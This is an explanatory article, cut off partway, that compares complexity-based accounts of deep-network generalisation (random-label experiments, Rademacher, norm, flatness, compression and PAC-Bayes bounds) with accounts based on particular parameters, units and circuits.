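# Whether generalisation in deep networks depends on identifiable parameters and units or on complexity

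## Generalisation, complexity and the parts of a network

A deep network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Training sets these numbers through many small corrections based on a set of examples. The network generalises when it also does well on inputs outside that set, which engineers can easily check by testing it on examples they held back from training. Explaining why a network generalises is much harder, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning (2026)* argues that a theory of such questions is only beginning to emerge.

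To explain generalisation, researchers in statistical learning theory study complexity, meaning how many different functions a network could have learned and how simple the learned function is. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability search the trained network for the parts that produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

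### A small network and its parts

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several image networks, one of which is small enough to describe completely. It classifies images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. After cropping, each image is 28 by 28 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 2,352 numbers that feed into 512 hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies these numbers by its own weights, sums the results, adds a constant (its bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ten output units, one for each class, then take weighted sums of the 512 outputs, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

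A parameter is a single trained number, either a weight or a bias. This network has 1,209,866 of them, about 24 for every training image. A unit is a single computing element, such as one of the 512 in this network. In larger networks, a unit can also be a feature map (a small filter applied across an image) or an attention head (a component of language models that moves information between words). A module is a whole layer with all its weights. This network has two, and the first holds more than 99 per cent of the parameters. Researchers also treat a weighted combination of units, or of parameters, as a single part, called a direction.

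A circuit is a set of connected units that carry out one identifiable computation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) gives a looser formal definition, under which a circuit is any part of the network's wiring that contains at least one path from an input to an output. In the example, a circuit might run from the pixels along the top edge, through four hidden units that respond to blue, to the output for "airplane".

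Researchers often use ablation to test whether a part of a trained network matters. They switch the part off or overwrite it and see what changes. For example, they might set the output of hidden unit 17 to zero, run the test images again and compare the accuracy with what it was before.

### The generalisation gap and the hypothesis space

Training error is the share of training examples that the trained network gets wrong, and test error is the share of held-back examples it gets wrong. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. The small network classified 100 per cent of its training images and 50.51 per cent of the test images correctly, a gap of 49.49 percentage points. Guessing would get 10 per cent of the test images right, so the network does generalise, though not well.

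In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) write the generalisation gap as $R[f] - R_S[f]$, where $f$ is the learned function, $R_S[f]$ is its average error on the training set $S$, and $R[f]$ is its expected error on a new example from the distribution that generated the data. Nobody can compute $R[f]$ exactly, but test error gives an estimate.

The hypothesis space is the set of all functions that the architecture can compute as its parameters vary, which in the example means all 1,209,866 of them. Capacity is how much this space can fit. The VC dimension, a classical measure of capacity, is the largest number of data points for which the space contains a matching function for each possible labelling. Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in the space matches labels set by coin flips, averaged over many rounds. Its value is 1 if the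 space contains a matching function for each possible set of flips.

Both of these are complexity measures, numbers meant to rise with the generalisation gap, and both describe the whole space of functions. Other measures describe the single function that training found. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning (2017)* argues that a bias towards simple functions can be enough for learning even when the space has high capacity. A measure can also describe the data, for instance by the number of bits needed to write down the labels.

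Classical theory connects the size of the space to the gap through bounds like the following, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for errors between 0 and 1:

$$R[f] - R_S[f] \le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_m + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of training examples and $\mathfrak{R}_m$ is the Rademacher complexity of the errors that functions in the space can make. With 50,000 examples and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is only about 0.005, so the bound depends almost entirely on the first term. For a two-class problem, a space that can fit any labels has $\mathfrak{R}_m = 1/2$. The bound is then useless, because it limits the gap to slightly more than 1, and no gap can exceed 1.

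### The random-label experiment

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues tested whether real image networks are in that position. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". The random labels stayed the same throughout training, so a network could learn them, but only image by image, because no rule connected the pictures to the labels. They kept the architectures and training settings unchanged but left out explicit regularisation, which covers techniques intended to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as penalising large weights (weight decay).

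Accuracies in per cent, without explicit regularisation:

| Network | Parameters | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
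| One hidden layer of 512 units (the example) | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image. All four networks fitted the random labels perfectly or nearly so, but did no better than chance on the test images. Training on random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. The result also held on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. The full-sized Inception V3 fitted 95.20 per cent of the random labels there. When trained on the real labels, the same network classified 59.80 per cent of held-back images correctly, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

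Regularisation does not account for the difference. Inception V3 still fitted 91.18 per cent of the random ImageNet labels when trained with weight decay and dropout (randomly silencing units during training). Removing the small Inception's regularisers reduced its accuracy on real labels only from 89.05 to 85.75 per cent. The small AlexNet was an exception, as it failed to converge on random labels when weight decay was on.

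Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, but test error rose steadily towards 90 per cent as the share of random labels grew. So a single network can learn the remaining real pattern while also fitting the noise.

The two versions of the 512-unit network share a hypothesis space and a training procedure, so any measure that depends only on those must be the same for both. But one classifies half the test images correctly and the other about a tenth, so the size of the hypothesis space cannot by itself explain the difference.

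This is a narrower conclusion than "complexity doesn't matter". *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 retrospective on the forum LessWrong, points out that the result counts against measures that depend only on the hypothesis space and on data-independent properties of the training algorithm. A measure of the learned function can still differ between the two networks. The experiment also didn't refute any theorem. Kawaguchi and colleagues observe that the classical bounds have the form "if capacity is small, the gap is small", which implies nothing about networks whose capacity is large. For a given data distribution and training set, the gap depends only on the function the network learned, not on the others it could have learned.

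The networks memorised the random labels, meaning that they fitted individual training examples in a way that does not carry over to new ones. Random labels leave nothing else to learn, but with real data it can be hard to tell whether a network has memorised. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power 100. A model that later outputs the right digits may have stored them, or it may be able to do the arithmetic.

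A network with room to memorise won't necessarily do so. The random CIFAR-10 labels contain about 166,000 bits of information, roughly one bit for every seven parameters in the example network. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, used random labels to estimate the capacity of small transformers, the architecture behind language models, and then trained them on division modulo a prime number. Some models with more than enough estimated capacity to store the training answers still generalised without memorising first, at least in some runs. Song and Ye's explanation is that smaller models find the general solution faster than they memorise the answers.

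### What "governs" can mean

The claim that complexity or certain units govern generalisation can mean that they predict it, that they explain it, or that changing them changes how well a network generalises. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

Predicting generalisation means telling, without looking at test results, which of several networks will have the smallest gap. Parameter count is a poor predictor in the table above. The network with the most parameters has a gap of 47.6 points, the small Inception has slightly fewer parameters and a gap of 14.25, and the network with the fewest parameters has the largest gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran tests of this sort on more than 40 complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*.

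An explanation has to show how the gap comes about, and it can be partly right while predicting poorly. Zhang and colleagues give an example from linear models, where many settings of the weights can fit the data exactly if there are more weights than training examples. Gradient descent starting from zero reaches the one with the smallest norm (roughly, the smallest weights overall). This partly explains why a model that could fit anything reaches a sensible solution. But on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised the norm of that solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent. A prediction based on the smaller norm would therefore have favoured the version with the higher test error.

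Testing whether generalisation causally depends on a measure calls for an intervention. The measure might track the generalisation gap only because both depend on a third factor, such as the learning rate, in which case lowering the measure would not narrow the gap. Jiang and colleagues systematically varied the training settings of more than 10,000 networks to look for relationships that might be causal.

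The usual intervention on parts of a network is ablation, and its results need careful interpretation. Suppose that switching off unit 17 lowers accuracy by ten points on both training and test images. The unit clearly matters for classifying images, but the gap between training and test accuracy is unchanged. If test accuracy fell while training accuracy stayed the same, that would be much stronger evidence that the unit matters for generalisation in particular.

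### What "identifiable" can mean

A part of a network is identifiable in one sense if a procedure, such as ablating each unit in turn, can pick it out from the others. In a stricter sense, it is identifiable only if there is a single correct answer about which part it is. Statisticians use the stricter sense for parameters that the data determine uniquely, and Méloux and colleagues apply it to explanations of networks.

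The parameters of the 512-unit network fail the strict test. Doubling every weight into a hidden unit, along with its bias, and halving every weight out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. So does swapping two hidden units together with all their connections. No amount of data could therefore single out one correct value for a given weight, and a label such as "unit 17" identifies a unit only within one trained copy of the network.

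Even within one trained copy of a network, there may be no single right answer about which units do a given job. Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). They checked its possible circuits exhaustively and found many that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Finding a circuit that works therefore does not show that it is the only correct one.

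### New data and unusual inputs

The generalisation gap concerns new data from the training distribution, meaning further examples from the same source as the training set. Unusual inputs, also called out-of-distribution inputs, are ones that this source rarely or never produces. A corner case is a single such input.

Whether an image is unusual for a network depends on the training data, not on how the image looks to a person. In one variant of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues scrambled the pixels of every training and test image in the same way. The results look like static, but the scrambled test images are ordinary for a network trained on scrambled images. Conversely, a person can easily recognise a dog in an infrared photograph, but the photograph is probably unlike anything in CIFAR-10.

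A small generalisation gap is weak evidence of how a network handles unusual inputs, because test error weights each kind of input by how often it occurs. Suppose one kind of image appears once in a million. A network that gets every such image wrong has an expected error only 0.0001 percentage points higher than one that gets them all right, and a test set of 10,000 images will most likely contain none. Two networks with the same gap can therefore behave in opposite ways on those images.

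### The three positions

On the complexity view, a network generalises because the function it learned is simple enough for the amount and difficulty of the data, regardless of how many other functions it could have computed. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) describes the approach as combining a flexible hypothesis space with a soft preference for simpler solutions.

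One view is that generalisation depends on specific parameters, units or circuits that researchers can find in the trained network. On this view, damaging those parts hurts performance on new data far more than damaging other parts.

On the distributed view, many parts of a network each contribute a little to its generalisation, and no small set of them accounts for it.

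## The case that complexity governs generalisation

Supporters of the complexity view have changed their measure of complexity several times, usually because the previous one gave no useful guarantee for networks of realistic size. They began by counting the functions a network could compute, then measured the size of its weights and the flatness of the solution. Most of the recent progress comes from measuring how briefly the learned function can be described.

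### From counting functions to measuring weights

The VC dimension of a deep network grows with its number of parameters, and so do the generalisation bounds based on it. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, quote a standard result that limits the generalisation gap to about $\sqrt{LW/m}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, where $L$ is the number of layers, $W$ the number of weights and $m$ the number of training examples. For the small CIFAR-10 network of the previous section, with two layers, 1.2 million weights and 50,000 images, the limit is about 7. Any limit above 1 is "vacuous", meaning that it guarantees nothing. The bound also loosens as networks grow, although larger networks often generalise better in practice.

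Theorists then turned to the weights that training actually produces. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. If all the layers have small norms, the network's output changes slowly as the input changes, which is one sense in which a function can be simple. The margin is the amount by which the score of the correct class beats the runner-up. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky combined the two in 2017, in a bound that grows in proportion to

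$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt{m}}\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\|A_\ell\|_\sigma$$

Here $B$ is the length of the largest input, $\gamma$ is the margin and $\|A_\ell\|_\sigma$ is the spectral norm of layer $\ell$. The full bound also has a factor for how far each layer's weights are from a reference point, such as their values before training. The bound must divide by the margin because doubling the last layer's weights doubles every margin without changing any prediction.

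Norms and margins can differ between two networks with the same architecture, so the random-label experiment doesn't rule them out. But bounds that multiply the layers' stretching factors together grow quickly with depth. If each of 20 layers stretches its input by a factor of 1.5, the product is above 3,000. An older bound uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and has a similar problem even when no layer stretches anything. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, point out that if each of $L$ layers passes on $r$ independent directions equally strongly, the number of examples this bound requires grows as $r^L$. With ten directions and five layers, that is a factor of 100,000. Later versions replace some of the worst-case stretching factors with sizes measured on the training data, which helps, but most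 norm-based bounds remain far from useful.

### Flat solutions

A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the training loss. Wilson measures flatness by effective dimensionality:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \alpha}$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the loss along one direction in parameter space, and $\alpha$ is a constant. A sharply curved direction adds nearly 1 to the sum and a flat one adds nearly 0, so the total is roughly the number of parameters that the data determine.

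Effective dimensionality can fall while the parameter count rises. Following earlier work by Maddox and colleagues, Wilson widened an image network step by step. Effective dimensionality rose until the network was just large enough to fit its training set, after which both it and test loss declined. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, describe a test in which Wu and colleagues used a specially built "attack" dataset to raise a standard network's test error from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The error closely followed a measure of flatness.

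However, the same function can be flat or sharp depending on how the network stores it. The rescaling from the previous section can shrink a hidden unit's outgoing weights 100-fold without changing any prediction, but the curvature along them rises 10,000-fold. Wilson accepts this objection but still thinks the link with generalisation is real, because flat solutions are easier to compress. If a parameter can change a lot without harm, a few digits are enough to store it.

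### Asking which functions are likely

One of Wilson's examples is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. When the data points lie on a line, the model fits a line, because using the higher terms would increase the penalty more than it reduced the error. When the points are pure noise, the model uses the higher terms and passes through every point. So it can fit anything and still generalise well from orderly data. Wilson also fits CIFAR-10 with a Gaussian process, a statistical model with no trained hidden units. It fits partly randomised labels perfectly and loses test accuracy gradually as the share of altered labels grows, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks did. This is a good argument for the complexity view, because the Gaussian process has no units or circuits that could explain the behaviour.

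The theory behind these examples is decades old. Before seeing the data, choose a weight $P(f)$ for every function $f$ in a countable list, so that the weights add up to at most 1. Then, for errors between 0 and 1, the following holds for all the functions at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R[f] \le R_S[f] + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

This is the countable-hypothesis bound, where $R[f]$ is again the expected error on new data and $R_S[f]$ the training error. For a single function fixed in advance, the chance that its expected error exceeds its training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. If each function is allowed a share $P(f)\,\delta$ of the total failure probability, solving $e^{-2mt^2} = P(f)\,\delta$ for $t$ gives the square root above. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so the chance that the bound fails for any of the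 functions is also at most $\delta$.

If all the functions on a finite list get equal weight, $\ln 1/P(f)$ is the logarithm of their number, so the bound depends on how many functions are on the list. With unequal weights, the hypothesis space can be enormous as long as training ends on a function with a large weight. One natural choice is to give weight $2^{-b}$ to a function described by a file of $b$ bits, which makes $\ln 1/P(f)$ equal to $b \ln 2$. The ideal $b$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. No algorithm can compute it in general, but any working compression scheme gives an upper limit.

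With 50,000 training examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the square root comes out as follows:

| Description length | Roughly equivalent to | Added to training error |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 bits | a file of one kilobyte | 0.24 |
| 144,000 bits | a file of 18 kilobytes | 1.00 |
| 1.2 million bits | one bit per parameter in the small network | 2.90 |
| 38.7 million bits | 32 bits per parameter in the small network | 16.4 |

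If a network compressed to 8,000 bits misclassifies 5 per cent of its training images, its true error is at most about 29 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound gives no guarantee for networks that need more than 144,000 bits.

Description length also separates real labels from random ones. A function that reproduces all the random CIFAR-10 labels is unlikely to have a description much shorter than the 166,000 bits the labels contain. That length is already over the limit, so a better compression scheme could not restore the guarantee. A network that has learned a real pattern may have a short description, even though it has the same architecture as the network that memorised random labels.

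A PAC-Bayes bound extends the idea from one function to a distribution over acceptable functions. It replaces $\ln 1/P(f)$ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution after training is from the prior distribution fixed before it. If a whole region of parameter space works equally well, the description only has to specify the region, not an exact point within it. Flatter solutions therefore take fewer bits to describe, which lowers the bound.

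### Guarantees for real networks

To compute such a guarantee, one trains the network by any method, compresses it, and puts the compressed network's training error and file size into the formula. The difficulty is compressing the network far enough without making it much less accurate. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues that limits the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters to 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent confidence, whereas guessing would give 90 per cent. For ImageNet, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists an error limit of 40.9 per cent for MobileViT, a compact image network. Parameter counting gives no useful guarantee for these networks, but the compression guarantees apply only to the compressed versions, not the originals.

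Language models are harder to cover because the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text depend on one another. Treating whole documents as the independent examples leaves modern models with hundreds of times more parameters than examples. Early bounds of that kind needed more than 100-fold compression, which crippled the models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, instead limit the error on each next token given the text before it. They measure error in nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits, and the penalty on top of the training loss is at most

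$$C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{quantisation gap}$$

$C$ is the model's description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $\Sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token. The quantisation gap is the increase in loss from storing the parameters with fewer bits.

Their worked example has a vocabulary of 50,000, three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, which is about the ratio that makes best use of a fixed computing budget. $C$ is then about 1/9 and the penalty about 1.8 nats. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the guaranteed loss is about 3.8 nats, which is like guessing at random among about 45 tokens. Guessing at random among the whole vocabulary would give a loss of about 11 nats.

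Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, a family with public checkpoints and training data, and found that it improved as the models grew. But the largest term, $C\ln V$, stayed the same, because they stored every model at four bits per parameter and kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed. A rougher estimate, based on how fast the loss falls during training, suggested that the information in a model grows only as about the square root of its parameter count. If so, $C$ should shrink with scale, but they made that estimate without constructing an actual code for the model.

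*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes a model by describing its training process instead of its final parameters. A student model generates candidate batches of text, using a random-number generator whose seed the sender and the receiver share. A teacher model, which trains on real text, picks one batch by a rule that makes the accepted batches follow the teacher's own distribution. The sender records only the index of the accepted batch, the student trains on that batch, and the cycle repeats. The receiver can rebuild the student exactly from the list of indices. Where the student's distribution already matches the teacher's, recording the choice takes almost no bits, so the length of the code depends on what the student learns from the teacher and not on the student's parameter count.

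The resulting codes use about one bit per parameter for models with the 20-to-1 ratio. In Finzi and colleagues' worked example, one bit per parameter and no quantisation gap would lower the penalty from 1.8 to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues report the best guarantees so far for language models with billions of parameters. These guarantees are tighter than those from a hypothetical four-bit compression that loses no accuracy, and they tighten further as the models grow. Larger models also compressed to fewer bits than smaller ones with the same loss, the opposite of what parameter counting would suggest.

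The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher that learned from real text. Measuring the code length requires a special training process, and producing the code can take impractically long. Both groups' bounds also concern the next token, so they don't show how well a model's longer outputs generalise.

The approach extends to later stages of training. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats a pretrained model as fixed in advance and describes only how its parameters change during further training, in which the model earns a reward when an automatic check confirms its answer.

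### Why training would find simple functions

All of these guarantees state that the learned function generalises if it has a short description. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't explain why the complexity is low. Valle Pérez and colleagues propose that it is low because simple functions take up far more of parameter space than complex ones.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested this on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can compute almost all of them. They drew up to ten billion random parameter settings. If every function were equally likely, seeing the same one twice would be very unlikely, but some appeared many times. The probability of the function ranked $r$ closely followed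 $1/(r \ln 2^{128})$, which gives the most common function a chance of about 1 in 89. Extrapolating from this curve, they estimated that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude.

The frequent functions were all simple. To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote out each function's 128 outputs as a string and calculated its Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is low when the string repeats a few patterns. The probabilities stayed below a limit from algorithmic information theory:

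$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is the estimated complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants that don't depend on the function. The intuition is easiest to see in an extreme case, where the output unit's bias outweighs everything the hidden units can send it. The network then gives the same answer to every input, whatever its other parameters are, so a huge number of settings produce this very simple function. A function with irregular outputs needs many weights to be right at the same time, so few settings produce it.

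The argument is less secure for trained parameters than for random ones. It assumes that training picks roughly evenly from all the parameter settings that fit the data. On the seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues compared how often two training methods found each function with how often approximate random sampling would, and the frequencies agreed closely, with some scatter. They used variants of stochastic gradient descent because the ordinary version failed to fit the data. They call the evidence promising and say the question needs much more work.

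Mingard, Louis and colleagues developed the argument in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), where they also examined the case in which the preference for simplicity disappears. Some initial settings make a network chaotic, meaning that its layers magnify small differences between inputs. In the fully chaotic limit, random parameters produce all functions equally often. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko report in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that, in this line of work, moving networks towards chaos weakened the simplicity bias and harmed generalisation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it comes from changing the bias and observing the effect on generalisation.

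Pakman and colleagues also looked at whether gradient training adds anything to this bias. Earlier results conflicted. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted its training set of up to 32 examples, and found that networks chosen this way generalised worse than those trained by gradient descent. Yang and colleagues used larger training sets and found that most well-fitting weight settings generalised about as well as the trained network, or better.

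Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1, on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images of digits or clothing. They then estimated how many weight settings reach each combination of training and test accuracy, using a sampling method from statistical physics. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This suggests that the training method matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture's bias matters more with more data. Still, 600 images is a very small training set, and ordinary networks don't have binary weights.

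Random sampling also connects the simplicity argument to the countable-hypothesis bound. Suppose a single random draw produces the target function with probability $p$. Random guessing then takes about $1/p$ draws on average to find it, so the search behaves like a choice from a list of $1/p$ functions. The logarithm of that number replaces $\ln 1/P(f)$ in the bound, and the raw parameter count doesn't appear.

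### How the difficulty of the data enters

A preference for simple functions helps only if the task has a simple solution. On the seven-input network, test error rose with the complexity of the target function, and the network did not generalise on random targets. Valle Pérez and colleagues also trained two architectures on 10,000 images from each of three datasets, after merging the ten classes of each dataset into two. Both networks fitted their training images perfectly, so the test error equals the generalisation gap:

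| Network | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, four layers | 2.3% | 7.1% | 32.0% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 3.1% | 7.0% | 34.1% |

Changing the architecture moved the error by about two points at most, while changing the data moved it by about 30. A PAC-Bayes bound based on the simplicity argument ranks the datasets in the same order. These results all use one training set size, so they don't show how quickly the error falls as data are added. On that question, Finzi and colleagues cite broader evidence that the curves relating a model's loss to its computing budget vary considerably with the kind of data and only weakly with the architecture.

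The countable-hypothesis bound helps explain why label noise flattens a learning curve, the plot of error against the number of training examples. With clean labels and a fixed rule to learn, the description length stays the same as the training set grows, so the bound's penalty shrinks. For an 8,000-bit function, it is 0.24 with 50,000 examples and 0.12 with 200,000. If 10 per cent of the labels in a ten-class problem are random and the network fits them all, each new example adds about 0.72 bits to the description, because the network has to store which labels are wrong and what those labels are. The description then grows in proportion to the dataset, and the penalty never falls below about 0.5. This limits the error the bound can guarantee and doesn't predict the actual error, but it shows how fitting noise can cancel the benefit of more data.

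Randomness and learnable structure are different kinds of complexity, and Qiu and colleagues separate them by measuring how long a description the trained model needs. They trained models on five billion tokens each of random strings, repeating strings, images and text. The models trained on random strings needed almost no description, because there was nothing to learn from a single pass, and those trained on repeating strings also needed almost none. Images led to much longer descriptions and text to the longest, even though text is more predictable than images. In another experiment, they trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the description length grew faster, and the generalisation guarantee was best after about one pass.

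### Counting only what a trained network uses

Many trained networks have weights at or near zero, or groups of units that all do the same thing. If complexity depends on what a network uses, a measure of it should ignore the parts the network doesn't use. Nong and Ledent proved a bound of this kind. When some weights are exactly zero, their bound has the same form as the parameter-counting bound at the start of this section, except that $W$ counts only the non-zero weights.

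For the small CIFAR-10 network, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit falls below 1 only if fewer than 25,000 of the 1.2 million weights, or about 2 per cent, are non-zero. The ignored factors matter, because just listing which 25,000 weights are non-zero takes about 176,000 bits, more than the 144,000 that the compression bound allows for the whole network.

Weights are rarely exactly zero after training, so Nong and Ledent also consider networks that are only approximately sparse. They split each layer into a few large weights, which they count, and many small ones, whose combined size they measure. They tested the resulting bound on CIFAR-10 networks with three convolutional and five fully connected layers, trained with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The bound was much tighter than one that counts every parameter. But they left out logarithmic factors in this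 comparison, and they say the bound is still vacuous for large, deep networks.

Ledent and colleagues instead use the rank of each layer, which is the number of independent directions it passes on. If the first layer of the small network had rank 10, it would count as about 23,500 parameters instead of 1.2 million. Rank can disagree with a count of non-zero weights. A layer that connects each input to its own single output has few non-zero weights but full rank, while a layer of rank one may have no zeros.

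These bounds bring the complexity view only partway towards the idea that particular parameters matter. Nong and Ledent's exact-sparsity bound is lower for networks with fewer non-zero weights, but it does not identify which weights generalisation depends on. It gives the same value for any two networks with the same training results and the same number of non-zero weights, wherever those weights are.

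Whole units can also become redundant. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer in the limit of infinite width, trained with weight decay and a vanishing amount of added noise. They proved that the units' incoming weights and biases line up along a finite number of directions. Units that share a direction respond to inputs identically apart from scale, so they act as one unit. The number of distinct directions, which they call the effective width, is at most $2\mathcal{P}-1$, where $\mathcal{P}$ is the number of ways a straight cut can divide the training inputs into two groups.

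This limit doesn't depend on the network's width, but it grows with the training set. Ten points in a plane allow up to 91 directions, and 100 points allow up to 9,901. Liang and colleagues say that controlling the effective width alone is often too weak for a non-vacuous guarantee. A network with few effective units computes a function with a limited number of linear pieces, but such functions still vary widely and can be extremely steep. They suggest obtaining a guarantee through a separate limit on how steep the learned function can be, which depends on the strength of the weight decay and the size of the training labels.

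## The case that particular parameters and units govern generalisation

The sparsity bounds in the previous section depend on how many weights a network uses, but not on which ones. Other theorists study what a single parameter, hidden unit or input feature contributes on new data.

### When examples agree about a parameter

Each training example gives each parameter a gradient, which measures how the loss on that example would change if the parameter increased slightly. Training averages these gradients and moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. If nearly all the gradients have the same sign, the gradients for new examples from the same distribution probably will too. If the signs are mixed, the average depends mostly on which examples happened to be in the training set, and the update may lower the loss only on those examples.

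Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, measured this agreement with the gradient signal-to-noise ratio. For parameter $j$ it is

$$r_j = \frac{\tilde g_j^{\,2}}{\rho_j^2}$$

where $\tilde g_j$ is the mean of the parameter's gradient over the data distribution and $\rho_j^2$ is its variance from one example to the next.

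The link with the generalisation gap is easiest to see for one parameter and one small step. The average gradient on $n$ training examples is $\tilde g + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a chance error with variance $\rho^2/n$. A step with learning rate $\lambda$ moves the parameter by $-\lambda(\tilde g + \varepsilon)$, which lowers the training loss by about $\lambda(\tilde g + \varepsilon)^2$. The expected value of that is $\lambda(\tilde g^2 + \rho^2/n)$. On a separate test set the average gradient is $\tilde g + \varepsilon'$, with an independent error $\varepsilon'$, so the same step lowers the test loss by about $\lambda(\tilde g + \varepsilon)(\tilde g + \varepsilon')$. The errors cancel on average, which leaves $\lambda \tilde g^2$. The gap therefore grows by $\lambda\rho^2/n$ in this step, and the share of the training improvement that carries over is

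$$\frac{\tilde g^2}{\tilde g^2 + \rho^2/n} = \frac{n r}{n r + 1}$$

With 10,000 training examples, a parameter with a ratio of 0.001 passes on 91 per cent of its improvement to new data, and one with a ratio of 0.00001 passes on 9 per cent. For a whole network, Liu and colleagues obtain

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_j W_j\,\frac{1}{r_j + 1/n}$$

where $R$ is the expected fall in test loss divided by the expected fall in training loss, and $W_j$ is the share of the fall in training loss that comes from parameter $j$.

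The derivation assumes that gradients on the training set and on the test set follow the same distribution. This is true at the start, but once a network has fitted its training examples, its gradients are small on those examples and larger on new ones. The assumption is therefore weakest when the network is memorising. To see how much this matters, Liu and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 to 15,000 MNIST digits, with up to half of the labels randomised, and measured both sides of the equation. The two sides were nearly equal early in training and diverged later, but they stayed highly correlated even after 2,500 passes through the data. In a deeper network on CIFAR-10, they were not quite equal even at the start, but they were again strongly correlated until training began to converge.

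The average ratio rose early in training and stayed high on real labels but stayed low throughout on random labels, although the training loss went to zero in both cases. Even on real labels, the average share of examples whose gradients had the same sign for a given parameter rose only from about 50 to about 56 per cent.

A small regression experiment comes closer to identifying particular units. The target was the product of two inputs plus a little noise, and the network had 20 hidden units and 200 training examples. When Liu and colleagues froze the first layer, which kept the hidden units from changing, the average ratio in the second layer fell and stayed low. When they trained both layers, it rose, and some parameters rose much more than others. They report five hidden units' correlations with the target before training and at the peak of their ratios. One went from 0.07 to 0.40 and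 another from −0.33 to 0.53, while a third hardly changed, from −0.21 to −0.27.

But this doesn't establish that a few parameters govern generalisation. Every parameter has a ratio, and the formula for $R$ averages over all of them. The result depends only on the total squared mean gradient and the total variance, so for given totals, $R$ is the same whether the signal is in ten parameters or ten million.

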